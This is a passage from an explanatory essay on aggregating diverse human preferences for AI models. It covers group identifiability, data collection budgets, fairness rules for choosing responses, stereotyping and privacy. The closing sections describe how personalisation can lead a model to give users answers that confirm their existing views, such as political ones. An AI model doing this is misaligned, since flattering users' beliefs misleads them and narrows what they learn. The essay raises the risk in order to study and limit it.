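Without known features, the developer needs longer rankings. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. In one population, half of people rank them A, B, C, D, and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In a second population, half rank them A, B, D, C, and the other half rank them B, A, C, D. Rankings of any three responses look the same in both populations, because the populations differ only in whether people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and no ranking of three responses contains both pairs. In general, separate rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses can't identify k groups.

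Li and colleagues lengthen the rankings by having a language model write more responses and assuming that annotators would rank these last. Their method grouped rankings 43.7% more accurately on average than simpler models did, but the extra information comes from the assumption, not from annotators. They tested the method on simulated people and on scores an AI model gave by several criteria, so the results don't show how well it separates real groups.

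*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies two ways to tell lasting differences between people from indifference: repeating questions to the same annotator and letting annotators abstain. It shows that each supplies information the other lacks. However, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of repetitions, some different populations still produce identical data. For example, two choices per person couldn't separate the 60–40 and 50–50 splits over candour.

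Different questions are more informative than repeated ones if a few shared features explain the answers. *Preference Completion* (2015) shows that the number of comparisons needed from each user is then roughly

number of features × (1 + number of responses / number of users)

ignoring logarithmic factors. With five features and as many users as responses, that is about ten comparisons each. For people who belong to distinct types, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, propose counting each response's wins and losses in a user's answers and grouping users by these totals, which are less noisy than the individual answers.

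### Who labelled what?

Most of these methods require a record of which answers came from the same person, but Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets usually don't keep annotator identifiers. HH-RLHF, for example, records which response an annotator preferred but not who the annotator was. PRISM links participants to their ratings, but each participant had only a few conversations and wrote their own prompts, so few judged the same responses. A developer could easily keep a code for each annotator. Barreto and colleagues point out that this would only preserve information that existed when the data were collected.

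A developer with a fixed budget also has to choose between asking more people and asking each person more questions. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's error in the training data can differ from its error in the whole population. The main term is proportional to

√((variation within people / answers per person + variation between people) / number of people)

Suppose the two kinds of variation are equal and the budget allows 10,000 answers. Asking 1,000 people ten questions each, rather than 100 people 100 questions each, cuts this term by about two-thirds. Asking 10,000 people one question each would reduce it further, and Barreto and colleagues show that this is the best allocation by their measure, which concerns the population as a whole. But one answer gives very little information about an individual's weights, so around ten answers from each of many people seems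 a better plan for a developer who wants to personalise responses.

### Five ways to treat two groups

A developer who knows exactly what each group wants still has to decide whom to satisfy. The central thesis of Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* is that every technical choice in learning from preferences is also a choice about fairness.

Suppose an AI assistant comments on people's first novels, and 70% of users want candour while 30% want tact. The table gives invented utilities on a common scale, although choices alone couldn't establish that scale.

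| Comment | Candour group (70%) | Tact group (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Frank | 7 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Mild | 4 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Gentle | 1 | 4 | 1.9 |

Five reasonable rules lead to five different policies:

| Rule | Comment |
|---|---|
| Maximise the average | Blunt |
| Do the best for the worst-off group | Mild |
| Minimise the largest regret | Frank |
| Serve groups in proportion to their size | Blunt 70% of the time, gentle 30% |
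| Personalise | Blunt for the candour group, gentle for the tact group |

Maximising the average counts every unit of benefit equally, whoever receives it. Someone who didn't know which group they would be in could expect the most benefit from this rule. But it gives the tact group nothing, and the result depends on the common scale used to compare the groups. If each of the tact group's units counted four times as much, frank comments would have the highest average.

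Helping the worst-off group ensures that the majority can't ignore a minority, but other people can lose a lot. Changing from frank to mild comments, for example, takes 3 units from each person in the candour group and gives only 1 to each person in the tact group. A very small group that is hard to please could impose the same loss on everyone else.

A group's *regret* is the utility it loses by not getting its favourite response. Chidambaram and colleagues combine their copies of the language model to minimise the largest regret. In their simulation of four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single DPO model. The rule protects each group from a large loss without lowering everyone to the level of a group that is never very satisfied. Its weakness is that responses nobody receives can affect the decision. Suppose the assistant could also flatter people, which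 would give the tact group 9 units and the candour group none. The rule would then switch from frank to mild comments, although it would never choose flattery.

Serving groups in proportion keeps minority views from disappearing, which may be valuable when many people use the same assistant for creative work. But individual users often get the wrong response. In the example, the candour group would get 7.3 units on average and the tact group 1.2. Frank comments for everyone would give them 7 and 2, with almost the same overall average. Barreto and colleagues make a similar point with a population split 51% to 49%: always choosing the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people, while choosing in proportion disappoints everyone about half the time. Showing users both a blunt and a gentle comment and letting them pick would be better. Ge and colleagues formalise this by choosing a set of responses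 and scoring the set only by each person's favourite.

Personalising gives both groups their favourite and has the highest average, 8.2 units. It is clearly the best of the five for the tone of comments on somebody's own novel, but it doesn't work for decisions that affect other people, such as whom a self-driving car should protect. For those decisions, the developer needs one policy and has to defend how it treats people who disagree.

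Economists also use a compromise called *Nash welfare*, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone 2 units with one that gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but Nash welfare is higher for the first response, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. In the novel example, this rule selects frank comments. Doubling one group's utilities wouldn't change the result, so the rule avoids part of the problem of comparing people. But the result does depend on which outcome counts as zero, and choices can't show that either.

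### Unstable groups and hasty guesses

The groups in a mixture may not be stable. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm's results depend on its starting point and that real preferences probably vary continuously. They defend using a few types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret and needs less data. That is a good defence if the developer only wants better predictions, but it is weaker if the developer names the groups and decides what each deserves, because another run might produce different groups.

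User-specific weights have a similar problem. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that infinitely many combinations of features and weights give the same scores. Feature 3 might seem to represent caution in one version and a mixture of caution and length in another. The predictions are the same either way, but a user's weight on feature 3 doesn't reliably describe that person's values.

Models may also stereotype people from a few answers. Suppose 80% of the candour group choose a frank comment over a mild one, and 80% of the tact group choose the mild one. A new user who chooses the frank comment once has a 90% chance of belonging to the candour group. One who chooses the mild comment once has only a 63% chance of belonging to the tact group, because that group is smaller. After three mild choices, that probability rises to 96%. Members of a minority therefore need to give more evidence before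 the assistant treats them as they wish.

Placing a user in a group also means assuming they share the group's other preferences. If most people in the candour group like long answers, a user who chose a frank answer once may start receiving long ones. Developers can reduce this risk by asking more questions, averaging over the groups instead of picking the most likely one, and letting users correct the result. Grouping people by their choices is also less crude than grouping them by nationality or age, which some developers might otherwise do.

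Linking answers to people creates a privacy risk. Barreto and colleagues need only a code that doesn't identify the rater, so a dataset can leave out names. But a long series of choices about politics or health can reveal a lot about someone, and could identify them if combined with other records. The risk is greater for users than for paid annotators, because a personalised assistant has to store each user's weights and link them to that user. A dataset for estimating how much the public disagrees needs only a few linked answers per person, so it can carry less risk than a personalised product.

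### When people get the answers they like

Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. If someone consistently prefers answers that confirm their political views, a model that accurately predicts their choices will learn to give them those answers. More data would make this worse, because the problem comes from predicting the user's preferences accurately.

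One reply is that a single reward model doesn't avoid the problem, because it can reward agreement with the majority of annotators. Another is that developers can limit what they personalise. Halpern and colleagues cite work calling for such limits, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they aim to adapt the style of responses. A user could then choose short or blunt answers without changing what the assistant says about vaccines.

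This separation is harder when a neural network has learned the features. There may be no single feature for agreement with the user that the developer could remove. A practical check would be to ask the same factual questions with many users' weights and see whether the claims change along with the tone.
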